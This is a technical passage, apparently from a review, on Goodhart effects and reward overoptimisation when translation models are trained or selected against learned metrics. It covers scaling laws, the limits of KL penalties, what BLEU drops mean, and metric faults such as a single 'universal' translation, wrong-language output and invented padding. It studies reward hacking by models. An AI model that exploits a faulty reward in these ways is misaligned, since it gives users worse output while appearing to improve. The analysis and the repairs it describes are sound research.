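Lucky errors of this kind can't explain a fall in quality or BLEU. If the errors are independent of both, they stay independent under tilting, because $e^{\lambda r}$ splits into one factor for quality and another for the error. The reward's covariance with quality is therefore the variance of quality, which is never negative, and its covariance with BLEU equals the covariance between quality and BLEU. So independent errors waste some of the training, but quality can't fall, and BLEU can fall only if better translations tend to have lower BLEU scores.

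Quality falls when the errors depend on the output. This happens in *extremal* Goodhart, where optimisation moves into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A metric may have learned a simplification that works only on ordinary cases, or the true relation may change at the extremes. The 2023 MetricX reward fits the first description, because it sometimes rose when a translation repeated itself. Good training data would contain few such translations, so nothing would have corrected the error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional and extremal variants to interpolation and extrapolation respectively, and warns that the extremal kind often appears with little notice.

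Because of the exponential weight, reward errors do the most damage when they affect the highest-scoring outputs. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives this for a reward that distorts true quality in different regions. When the distortion affected the highest-scoring outputs, results looked acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapsed as the divergence grew. A metric that is accurate on average can therefore still be a poor training target if it misjudges the outputs it scores highest.

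*Causal* Goodhart arises when a policy changes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves an agent that manipulates the measure for its own purposes, and it isn't needed to explain the translation experiments.

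BLEU can also fall when the reward has no flaws. If the reward in the invented example were true quality, strong enough optimisation would leave only the good paraphrase, which has a quality of 0.95 and a BLEU of 25, more than four points below the start. Two aims that both matter to readers can also conflict. A reward that measures fluency perfectly may lead a model to blur details of the source, and that loss of accuracy is real damage. In all these cases the covariance is negative, so we can't identify the cause from its sign.

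### How the gap grows with optimisation

Finding where quality peaks requires measuring it at many points during optimisation, which is expensive with human raters. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and the team held back a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels. Then they optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, using PPO or best-of-n selection, and tracked the gold model's score.

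The gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the distance from the starting model, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. The square root comes from the tilted distribution. For small $\lambda$, the reward rises by about $\lambda$ times its variance, while the KL divergence is about half of $\lambda^2$ times the variance, an approximation that also appears in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (2025). The reward gain is therefore roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

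In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$. They say the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

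Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaked later and higher with larger proxies, because $b$ shrank as the proxy grew while $a$ stayed nearly the same. The researchers attribute the $b$ term mostly to extremal Goodhart and interpret its decline as growing robustness. More preference data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies were little better than chance. Four times as much data gave a substantial improvement, but four passes over the same data were no better than one. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it performed better at the start, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

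The gold standard was a model from the same family as the proxies, so the experiment doesn't measure errors they shared or any gap between the labels and what people want. The constants can't be carried over to translation, but the shape of the curve has appeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of true quality. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without online training.

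KL divergence is a poor yardstick for comparing methods. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same progress, and the two looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward. They calculated the best-of-n values with the usual formula,

$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 3.6 for $n = 100$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, however large $n$ is, while the formula grows without limit. It is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to come up twice among the n samples. Long answers usually meet that condition, but a short sentence with one obvious translation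 may not.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to show that a single peak is inevitable. Their theorem says that, for best-of-n and tilted distributions, true quality changes direction at most once. As stated, this is too strong. A counterexample has four outputs with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, qualities of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and starting probabilities proportional to $1$, $e^{-3}$, $e^{-12}$ and $e^{-27}$. Under exponential tilting with strength $\lambda$, average quality is 0.05 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.91 at 6, 0.09 at 12 and 0.99 at 20. The result does hold if quality rises and then falls as the reward increases, a plausible pattern for many faulty rewards. But where good and bad outputs alternate along the reward scale, a first drop in quality doesn't prove that further training would be useless.

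### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty doesn't correct a faulty reward, which is why *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge". In the tilted distribution, changing the penalty only changes $\lambda$. A suitable penalty would hold $\lambda$ near 6 in the invented example, but no penalty would remove the exploit while keeping the paraphrase.

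Gao and colleagues' measurements agree with this. In their runs, the gold score depended on the policy's distance from the starting model, with or without a penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold score. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

A KL penalty can fail more completely if the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while their outputs are no better than before. The construction raises the probability of rewards above some threshold $t$ to $1/t$, which adds at least about 1 to the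 average reward. If rewards above $t$ originally had probability $t^{-3}$, a heavy tail, the KL divergence is about 0.08 for $t = 100$ and 0.002 for $t = 10{,}000$, so the penalty restrains more extreme exploits less. If they had probability $e^{-t}$, a light tail, the divergence is 0.94 and 1.00 for the same two thresholds.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty raises quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. This can fail if the errors depend on quality. In their counterexample, the reward is correct on average at every level of quality, but its errors are large for ordinary outputs and zero for unusually good or bad ones. Selecting very high rewards then picks out ordinary outputs with large positive errors, and average quality returns to where it began.

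Heavy tails probably don't explain the failures in translation. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found mostly light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one for 1% of outputs would have added 13 units of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. The MetricX reward in the 2023 experiment ran from 0 to 1, and a bounded reward can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. But the reward in the invented example is bounded too, and quality still collapsed because the worst output had the largest error. Kwa and colleagues likewise suggest that Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation with apparently light-tailed rewards because error and quality were not independent.

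*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, the average squared relative change in probability under the starting model. For complete outputs, the average error can then rise by no more than the errors' standard deviation times the square root of the divergence. This holds even for heavy-tailed errors if their variance is finite, so the exploits that Kwa and colleagues constructed can no longer produce large errors with little divergence. The chi-squared divergence still only limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, and keeping the policy close also gives up improvements that lie further away.

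How much movement to allow should depend on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a simplified case in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality. With $M$ preference comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

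Optimising beyond a divergence of about $\log M$ gains nothing, because the data aren't enough to identify better answers. Adding data also helps slowly, since squaring the number of comparisons raises this limit by only about 41%.

The team tested the prediction in a larger version of the gold-reward design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted that proxy slightly better. The results clearly support slow growth but don't settle its exact form. The team also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the experiments don't show whether the rule holds when reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

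## Whether a lower BLEU score means a worse translation

BLEU can fall whether translations get better or worse, so human ratings are needed to tell which has happened. Two teams collected ratings of translations whose BLEU score had fallen by about eight points after optimisation against a learned metric. One team trained a model to score higher on BLEURT, and the other only used MetricX to choose among a model's outputs. In both cases the learned metric's score improved, but raters saw little overall difference in quality.

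### One reference among many good translations

BLEU was designed to allow several references per sentence, so a phrase counts if it matches any of them. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn note in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) that researchers in recent years have used only one, which makes the score depend on one translator's choices among many acceptable ones.

Those choices can be slightly odd, because translators tend to keep the word order and phrasing of the source even where someone writing freely would not, a style called *translationese*. Suppose the reference for a German sentence is "In the year 2019 a new bridge was built by the city." A translation that differs only in using "constructed" instead of "built" has a BLEU score of 76. "The city built a new bridge in 2019." is better English and means the same, but its BLEU score is 0 because it shares no run of four words with the reference.

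Supervised training favours the stiff version because the model learns to imitate references, and the test references usually come from the same kind of source as the training ones. A reference-free reward does not directly encourage the model to keep the translators' habits. If the model drops them, BLEU falls, but readers may well prefer the result.

### How well BLEU ranks translation systems

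Mathur and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings for 1,362 pairs of systems entered at WMT in 2019. When two systems differed by a statistically significant amount of BLEU but by less than 3 points, people saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. When the difference was 3 to 5 points, people still rated about a quarter of the pairs as similar in quality. When the difference in BLEU was not significant, people still preferred one of the two systems about half the time.

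A high correlation between BLEU and human ratings can make BLEU look more reliable than it is, because most metrics give low scores to terrible systems, and a few such systems are enough to raise the correlation. For English–German, leaving out two systems whose quality was very different from the rest lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81. For English–Kazakh, it fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when such outliers were left out. The correlation for ESIM, a learned metric, fell less, from 0.99 to 0.93 for English–German and from 0.98 to 0.90 for English–Kazakh.

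Researchers often cite a stronger claim, that BLEU's agreement with people vanishes or turns negative among the best systems. The WMT 2019 organisers saw this in some language pairs among the top four systems. Mathur and colleagues were more cautious, because correlations over four systems are very unstable. For German–English, BLEU disagreed almost perfectly with people on the systems ranked first to fourth, but agreed almost perfectly on those ranked second to fifth. They concluded that there were too few systems to tell whether BLEU gets less reliable as quality rises.

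Rule-based translation systems, which relied on hand-written grammars and dictionaries, tended to get low BLEU scores even when people rated them highly. Mathur and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why BLEU correlated poorly with human ratings for most of 2006 to 2012. BLEU seems to be least fair when it compares systems that word things differently, and a model trained with reinforcement learning on a learned metric may word things differently from a supervised model.

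Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022), who organised WMT's evaluation of metrics, gave their *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* the subtitle "Stop Using BLEU – Neural Metrics Are Better and More Robust".

The 2025 round complicates that advice. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, scored metrics by soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how well a metric's confidence that one system beats another matches the confidence that human ratings support. A control that saw only the source text, and so knew nothing about the translations, scored 0.51. These are averages over 14 language pairs:

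| Metric | All systems | Only systems unlikely to have been tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted to rate translations | 0.849 | 0.840 |

On the full set, BLEU agreed with human judgements more closely than COMET-22 or MetricX-25 did. CometKiwi-22, a common reward in reference-free training, was barely better than the control. Part of the reason is that some of the translation systems had been tuned on automatic metrics. When the organisers removed every system that might have been, COMET-22 did as well as BLEU (second column). They advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in training it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns of the same problem in that year's main translation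 contest, where automatic scores may favour systems that use a metric to pick their outputs.

BLEU's row is evidence against assuming that drops in BLEU are harmless. If BLEU routinely marked down good systems because they had been tuned on learned metrics, removing those systems should have made it more accurate, but its accuracy didn't change. This evidence is only indirect, because removing systems also changes which others get compared, and errors in different language pairs could cancel out.

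The 2025 test was also unusual in that the organisers chose difficult source texts, used paragraph-length passages and covered languages in which some systems failed badly. They can't fully explain why the overlap metrics did so well, so it would be rash to conclude that BLEU is now generally better than COMET.

In the same data, BLEU was less accurate for language pairs with weaker reference translations. Raters scored the professional references without treating them as the standard. The reference alone ranked first in five language pairs, but it ranked near the middle in three others, including English–Chinese, where it placed between 11th and 13th of 19. BLEU's accuracy was 0.15 lower in the three pairs with weak references than in the five with strong ones, while COMET-22's was only 0.04 lower. The language pairs differ in other ways too, but a gap this large fits the explanation that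 similarity to a reference is a less reliable measure of quality when the reference is poor.

BLEU is much weaker on individual translations. In English–Serbian translation, some systems used the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues found that the best BLEU cut-off for identifying catastrophic translations had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of only 18%, compared with 86% for a second human rater.

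### A model trained on BLEURT

The best-documented case for the harmless reading comes from Shu and colleagues, who trained translation models on BLEURT and then asked people about the results. At each training step the current model proposes ten translations of a sentence by beam search. BLEURT identifies the best of them, $y^+$, and the worst, $y^-$, and training minimises a *contrastive-margin loss*:

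$$L(\theta) = \max\left(0,\ \alpha\left[R(y^+) - R(y^-)\right] - s_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + s_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right)$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the model's own score for a translation. The loss reaches zero once the model scores the best candidate above the worst by a margin proportional to the difference in their BLEURT scores. The team first compared the best candidate with the one the model currently scored highest. This was unstable because the highest-scoring candidate was sometimes also a good translation, and lowering its score could let a worse one rank first.

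They fine-tuned models for four language pairs and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward. For comparison, they trained a second set of models with smoothed BLEU as the reward.

| Language pair | BLEU: supervised | BLEU: trained on BLEU | BLEU: trained on BLEURT | BLEURT: supervised | BLEURT: trained on BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
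| Romanian–English | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian–English | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese–English | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

BLEURT rose by more than 10% for every language pair, and by 80% for Russian. These percentages make the change look larger than it is, because BLEURT has no natural zero and the Russian model's score started close to 0. BLEURT scores across the supervised models' outputs had a standard deviation of 0.48, so the gains range from about 0.02 to 0.14 standard deviations.

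BLEU fell in three of the four pairs, and for Japanese it fell by eight points, as much as in the 2023 PPO run. The Japanese–English model's translations had also changed far more than the others'. They differed from the supervised model's by an average of 12.3 word edits in sentences of about 26 words, compared with fewer than five edits for German and Russian. Generating training candidates by beam search may have protected BLEU in Ramos and colleagues' experiments, but it didn't here.

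Shu and colleagues hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk for German, Russian and Japanese. To compare two models, they had three raters judge each of 50 sentences per language pair and took the majority vote. Raters judged adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency and coverage (whether anything is missing). The table gives the share of sentences on which the BLEURT-trained model did better or worse than the supervised one; most of the rest were ties.

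| Criterion | All three pairs: better | All three pairs: worse | Japanese–English: better | Japanese–English: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 24% | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Fluency | 21% | 21% | 24% | 22% |
| Coverage | 23% | 17% | 22% | 20% |

The paper concludes that training on BLEURT tends to improve adequacy and coverage, and calls the evidence on coverage clear, but the sample is too small to support this. With at most 150 sentences, the BLEURT-trained model had about 35 wins and 26 losses against the supervised model on coverage. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time, and the adequacy split was even narrower. The model trained on BLEU had the same six-point lead over the supervised model in coverage and a larger lead in adequacy, 26% to 16%. When raters compared the two trained models directly, the BLEURT-trained one was slightly ahead on adequacy,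 27% to 23%.

The ratings do show that losing eight points of BLEU did no obvious harm. The Japanese–English model lost more than a quarter of its BLEU, and if its quality had fallen as much, even 50 sentences would probably have revealed it. Few raters could read the source language, so they mostly worked from the reference, and any bias in their judgements should have favoured translations that resembled it. A moderate loss of quality could still have gone unnoticed.

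The team also read 40 translations on which the two metrics strongly disagreed, with BLEURT up by at least 0.3 and smoothed BLEU down by at least 3%. They judged 25 to be better than the supervised model's versions, 10 similar and 5 worse. In one translation, the reference mentioned "recent scientific achievements" and the model had changed "modern scientific breakthroughs" to "the latest scientific breakthroughs", a small improvement in meaning that doesn't raise the BLEU score. But choosing examples with large BLEURT gains makes improvements more likely, so 25 out of 40 isn't representative of the model's output in general.

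### Choosing by a metric without training

BLEU and a learned metric can disagree even when the translation model is not trained further. In one experiment, researchers sampled 128 translations of each source sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro language model and used a metric to pick one. With a reference-free metric, they took the translation with the highest score. A reference-based metric needs a reference translation, so they used *minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding*, which treats the other samples as references and picks the translation that the metric rates closest to them on average. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model writes its most probable word at each step.

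Choosing by MetricX improved the average MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.656, where lower is better. Sentence-level BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1.

Raters then marked the errors in the translations under MQM. The test covered translation from English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Swahili and Hausa, and from Chinese into English, with 400 source passages sampled for each pair. The same rater marked every version of a passage, so a strict rater couldn't disadvantage one method. The table gives error points averaged over the six language pairs, so lower is better. "Other" covers style, terminology and local conventions.

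| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.52 |
| Chosen by MetricX | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| Chosen by MetricX-QE | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| Shortlisted by MetricX-QE, then chosen by MetricX | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 1.53 |
| Chosen by an ensemble of metrics | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| The same ensemble without overlap metrics | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.28 |
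| Human reference | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 1.80 |

The chosen translations had much better MetricX scores than the greedy ones, but people found them no better overall. The totals were nearly equal, but the chosen translations had fewer errors of style and terminology and more errors of accuracy, which usually matter most to readers. For Chinese–English, the chosen translations were significantly worse than the greedy ones (3.15 against 2.56, where lower is better). For English–Hindi they scored better (0.70 against 0.95), but the difference was not significant.

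In one Chinese example, the narrator of a story asks an online seller whether an order has been sent, and the seller replies, roughly, "not yet, can ship in the afternoon". MBR decoding with MetricX selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave this translation 10 penalty points for accuracy errors, but MetricX scored it well above the greedy translation, which was correct. The researchers point out that MBR decoding with MetricX doesn't use the source, so it can select a fluent translation with a mistake that recurs in many of the samples.

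People rated the translations chosen by MetricX-QE significantly worse overall than greedy ones, but six other learned metrics, from the MetricX, COMET and CometKiwi families, all scored them higher. Because of this kind of *metric interference*, a gain on a second learned metric is weak evidence that the first was right about the translations improving.

The ensembles did better. They rank the 128 translations by each of several metrics and keep the one with the best average rank. The researchers suggest that each metric overrates different bad translations, so a mistake that one metric misses is likely to lower the score from another. In the shipping example, COMET-22 and CometKiwi both scored the out-of-stock version below the greedy one, and the ensemble did not select it. Diversity seems to matter more than the number of metrics, since combining two from the MetricX family gained nothing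 over greedy decoding. Including BLEU and similar metrics in the ensemble made almost no difference to the raters' scores, at 1.27 against 1.28.

The ratings of the human references also support the view that the drop in BLEU is harmless. The references had more errors than Gemini's greedy translations overall, and in every language pair except Chinese–English. BLEU was therefore rewarding resemblance to translations that raters considered worse than the model's own. Across all the rated translations, sentence-level BLEU had a rank correlation with human scores of only 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the language pair. The correlation for MetricX was 0.07 to 0.25, which isn't much better. Most of these translations had been selected using metrics, so the sample is a hard test for metrics.

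Earlier work was more encouraging. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* found that choosing translations by BLEURT significantly improved human ratings. The Gemini team suggests that older models made more fluency and style mistakes, which metrics are good at removing. Newer models seldom make these mistakes, so the metric's biases now outweigh the improvements it can make. If that's right, the same reward could help a weak translation model but not a strong one, and results from 2021 or 2022 are a poor guide to current systems.

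Gemini's weights never changed, and the model had already produced every translation in the comparison, so neither unstable training nor policy drift can explain the loss of eight BLEU points. Selecting translations with a learned metric was enough to cause it, as it was when Ramos and colleagues lost more than five points by selecting with COMET-QE. A similar fall during reinforcement learning, such as the 2023 PPO result, therefore needn't come from anything specific to reinforcement learning.

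### What a fall in BLEU can establish

A gap of eight BLEU points between two ordinary translation systems would be strong evidence that the lower-scoring one is worse. Lavie and colleagues estimate that a gap of 3.0 BLEU is enough for 80% confidence that people would see a significant difference in the same direction. But that estimate pools many kinds of system, most of which were not earlier and later versions of one model optimised against a learned metric. In the two cases closest to that description, human ratings hardly changed despite gaps of about eight points.

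On its own, a fall in BLEU shows only that the wording has moved away from the reference. In the Gemini result, the translations were about as good as before on average, and the apparent gain in MetricX was mostly an artefact of that metric. A developer would have been badly wrong to expect the improvement the MetricX scores suggested, or to conclude from the BLEU score that the translations had become a third worse.

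These two cases are still only a loose guide to the PPO run. Both used translations that the model already gave high probability or had sampled without any change to its weights, which makes gibberish rare, and the learned metric rose along with the rewording. PPO's reward barely rose, so a real loss of quality is more likely there than in the two cases that people rated.

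## Faults in learned translation metrics that training finds

In the two cases where people rated translations after BLEU had fallen by about eight points, they saw little change in quality. In other experiments the translations became plainly worse, and the researchers could identify the fault in the reward that caused the decline. Training can exploit a fault only if the bad output scores higher than good translations and the starting model sometimes produces it.

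### One translation for every sentence

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used minimum risk training to optimise six metrics in turn. They started from small supervised models that translated between English and German, Chinese or Finnish, and generated 12 candidate translations per sentence with beam search. The metrics were BLEU, BLEURT, COMET, BERTScore, BARTScore and UniTE. BERTScore compares vectors for the individual words of the output and the reference. BARTScore uses the probability that a language model called BART assigns to one text given another. UniTE is a learned metric with the same type of encoder as COMET.

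The table shows how much each score changed in English-to-German translation when the optimised metric was at its highest. A fall of more than 100% means the score went from positive to negative.

| Metric optimised | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +5% | +4% |
| COMET | −15% | +2% | +13% | +11% |
| UniTE | −32% | −0.4% | +3% | +19% |
| BLEURT | −100% | +15% | −435% | −423% |
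| BARTScore | −100% | −80% | −574% | −397% |

The model trained on BLEURT almost stopped translating. On a test set of 3,003 sentences, it produced the same German hotel review 689 times and a copy with one extra capital letter another 386 times. The review praises the hotel's location and obliging staff in clumsy German, with a garbled word for "helpful". Its BLEURT score was 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against the letter "a", and 0.83 against a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. For this kind of text, the score hardly depended on whether the output was related to the reference.

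That independence also helps to explain how one sentence could come to dominate the output. The hotel review gets a high score for every source sentence, so once it appears among the candidates, each batch of training can make it more probable, whereas a better wording for one source sentence usually doesn't help with the next. BLEURT took 5,750 updates to reach its highest value, while COMET took at most 800 in any language direction. The team kept the checkpoint that scored highest on the optimised metric, so they selected the collapsed model.

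Yan and colleagues trace the review to the translation model's training data, which contained many hotel reviews. The model could therefore produce such sentences easily from the start, even for an unrelated source. This does not explain why BLEURT scored the review so highly. The team suspects that BLEURT's training data, which drew on translation corpora and included a lot of artificial text, had a similar bias, but they did not test this by retraining BLEURT.

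With BARTScore as the reward, the German-to-English model collapsed differently, and its most common output was the word "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. BARTScore rates text by the probability a language model assigns to it, and Yan and colleagues suggest that this favours text that is easy to generate. When they rewarded only the probability of the reference given the output, the translation model learned a suffix that it could add even to a correct translation without lowering the score.

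The BLEURT collapse was severe from English into German and Chinese, but in all three directions into English, COMET and UniTE rose along with BLEURT. Shu and colleagues also trained models on BLEURT, and people rated the translations about as highly as before. Those models all translated into English, so the result provides little evidence about BLEURT as a reward for other target languages.

Optimising COMET caused no collapse. BLEU fell by 15%, about four points from a starting score of 28.4, and Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had moved towards translations with the same meaning in different words. The rise in UniTE is only weak support for this, because UniTE shares COMET's encoder and metrics with the same encoder tend to agree. BLEURT, which has a different encoder, also rose, but by less than 2%. The experiment had no human ratings, so it is unclear whether the drop in BLEU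 reflects worse translations.

The team tried two repairs on the English–German BLEURT run. The first mixed the metric-based loss with the ordinary supervised loss, which rewards each word of the reference:

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{metric}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{supervised}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore held steady and the learned metrics rose. Stopping the original run before it collapsed gave larger gains on the learned metrics but lowered BLEU and BERTScore somewhat.

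The second repair added BERTScore, which works word by word, to the BLEURT reward, and this prevented the collapse. To check for repeated outputs, the team measured the entropy of the model's translations, which is highest when every sentence is different. Training on BLEURT alone gave an entropy of 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. Adding BERTScore raised it to 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences.

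Yan and colleagues present both repairs as ways of adding word-level information. But COMET judges whole sentences, as BLEURT does, and combining the two restored the entropy just as fully and raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. Combining metrics with different faults may be enough, as with the metric ensembles that improved Gemini's translations.

### Padding and the wrong language

A universal translation is easy to spot, but training can also spread more ordinary errors, as He, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*. They used three QE metrics as rewards, two from the COMET family and a reference-free version of UniTE. With each metric, they trained Llama-2-7B, a general language model, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a multilingual translation model. They did this separately for English with German and Chinese, and for a low-resource group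 of English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech in both directions, which gave 12 settings.

The training method was reward-ranked fine-tuning, or RAFT, with eight candidate translations for each of 1,024 sentences per round.

One example is a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. COMET-QE-DA, one of the QE metrics, gave 2.84 to a correct English translation, 4.58 to a German translation, and 5.60 to a version that added five invented tips about sensible drinking. If all three had been among the eight candidates, the model would have trained on the version with the invented tips.

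The wrong-language fault comes from the shared vector space that makes QE possible, which gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors whatever their language. The metric receives only the source and the translation, not the language the user asked for. For this reason, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) left CometKiwi out of their wrong-language test in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*.

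A reference reduces the problem without removing it. Zouhar and colleagues gave COMET-22 the outputs of one commercial system in several languages, using Russian references for English source sentences. These were the average scores:

| Output | COMET-22 |
|---|---|
| Russian translation | 0.853 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 |
| Unrelated but fluent Russian | 0.463 |
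| Nothing at all | 0.316 |

A Ukrainian translation, useless to many readers of Russian, lowered the score by less than 0.06. An empty output still scored more than a third as high as a real translation. CometKiwi scored 8 of 550 real German-to-English translations below an empty line. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score to zero for empty and wrong-language outputs, and checking results with BLEU or chrF, which score such outputs almost zero.

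In the training runs of He and colleagues, wrong-length and wrong-language outputs stayed rare through the early and middle rounds and could then surge. Selecting the best of eight can produce this pattern. If a faulty output has probability $p$ and always beats the others, it becomes the training target with probability

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

which is about $8p$ when $p$ is small. If the model matched its new targets exactly after each round, a fault with a frequency of 0.1% would rise to 0.8%, then 6%, 40% and 98%. Real updates are much smaller, so the spread takes longer, but the share still grows by multiplication.

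On the test sets, average BLEURT ended below its starting value in 4 of the 12 settings. One loss was only 0.2 points, but the other three were between 7.5 and 19.2 points, all from NLLB on the low-resource languages. The table shows NLLB's results with COMET-QE-DA as the reward. Each cell gives the score before training, after RAFT, and after RAFT+, the repaired version described below.

| Direction | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
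|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 83.1 / 85.2 / 84.5 | 70.2 / 72.5 / 71.3 | 50.6 / 52.1 / 51.2 |
| Ukrainian–English | 71.1 / 64.7 / 77.7 | 62.7 / 33.2 / 67.0 | 45.3 / 10.2 / 55.1 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | 73.2 / 70.5 / 83.1 | 61.5 / 29.7 / 70.3 | 36.6 / 10.2 / 49.7 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 57.3 / 73.8 / 72.0 | 43.4 / 30.1 / 55.1 | 25.7 / 10.3 / 43.3 |
| Average | 71.2 / 73.6 / 79.3 | 59.4 / 41.4 / 65.9 | 39.5 / 20.7 / 49.8 |

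After RAFT, average COMET rose by 2.4 points while BLEURT fell by 18.0. With UniTE as the reward, COMET rose by 2.3 points and BLEURT fell by 19.2. For Czech to Ukrainian, COMET rose by more than 16 points while chrF fell by more than half. The researchers read the outputs and found severe wrong-language errors. They suggest that COMET is vulnerable to the same fault as the COMET-based reward.

The fall in word overlap here reflected real damage that reference-based COMET did not detect. Anyone who discounted the fall in BLEU or chrF because of the Gemini experiment would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Scores for each direction are also more informative than the averages, because English to Ukrainian improved on all three metrics while the other three directions collapsed.

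RAFT+ adds a rule to the reward:

$$r^{+}(x,y) = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } |y|/|x| \notin [L,U] \text{ or } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ r(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $|y|/|x|$ is the translation's length divided by the source's, and a language identification program checks the language. He and colleagues set the limits $L$ and $U$ to cover the most common half of the length ratios in the supervised training data, so the rule also rejects about half of the human translations. This is acceptable when the model writes eight candidates and only one is needed, but the rule would be far too strict as a test of quality.

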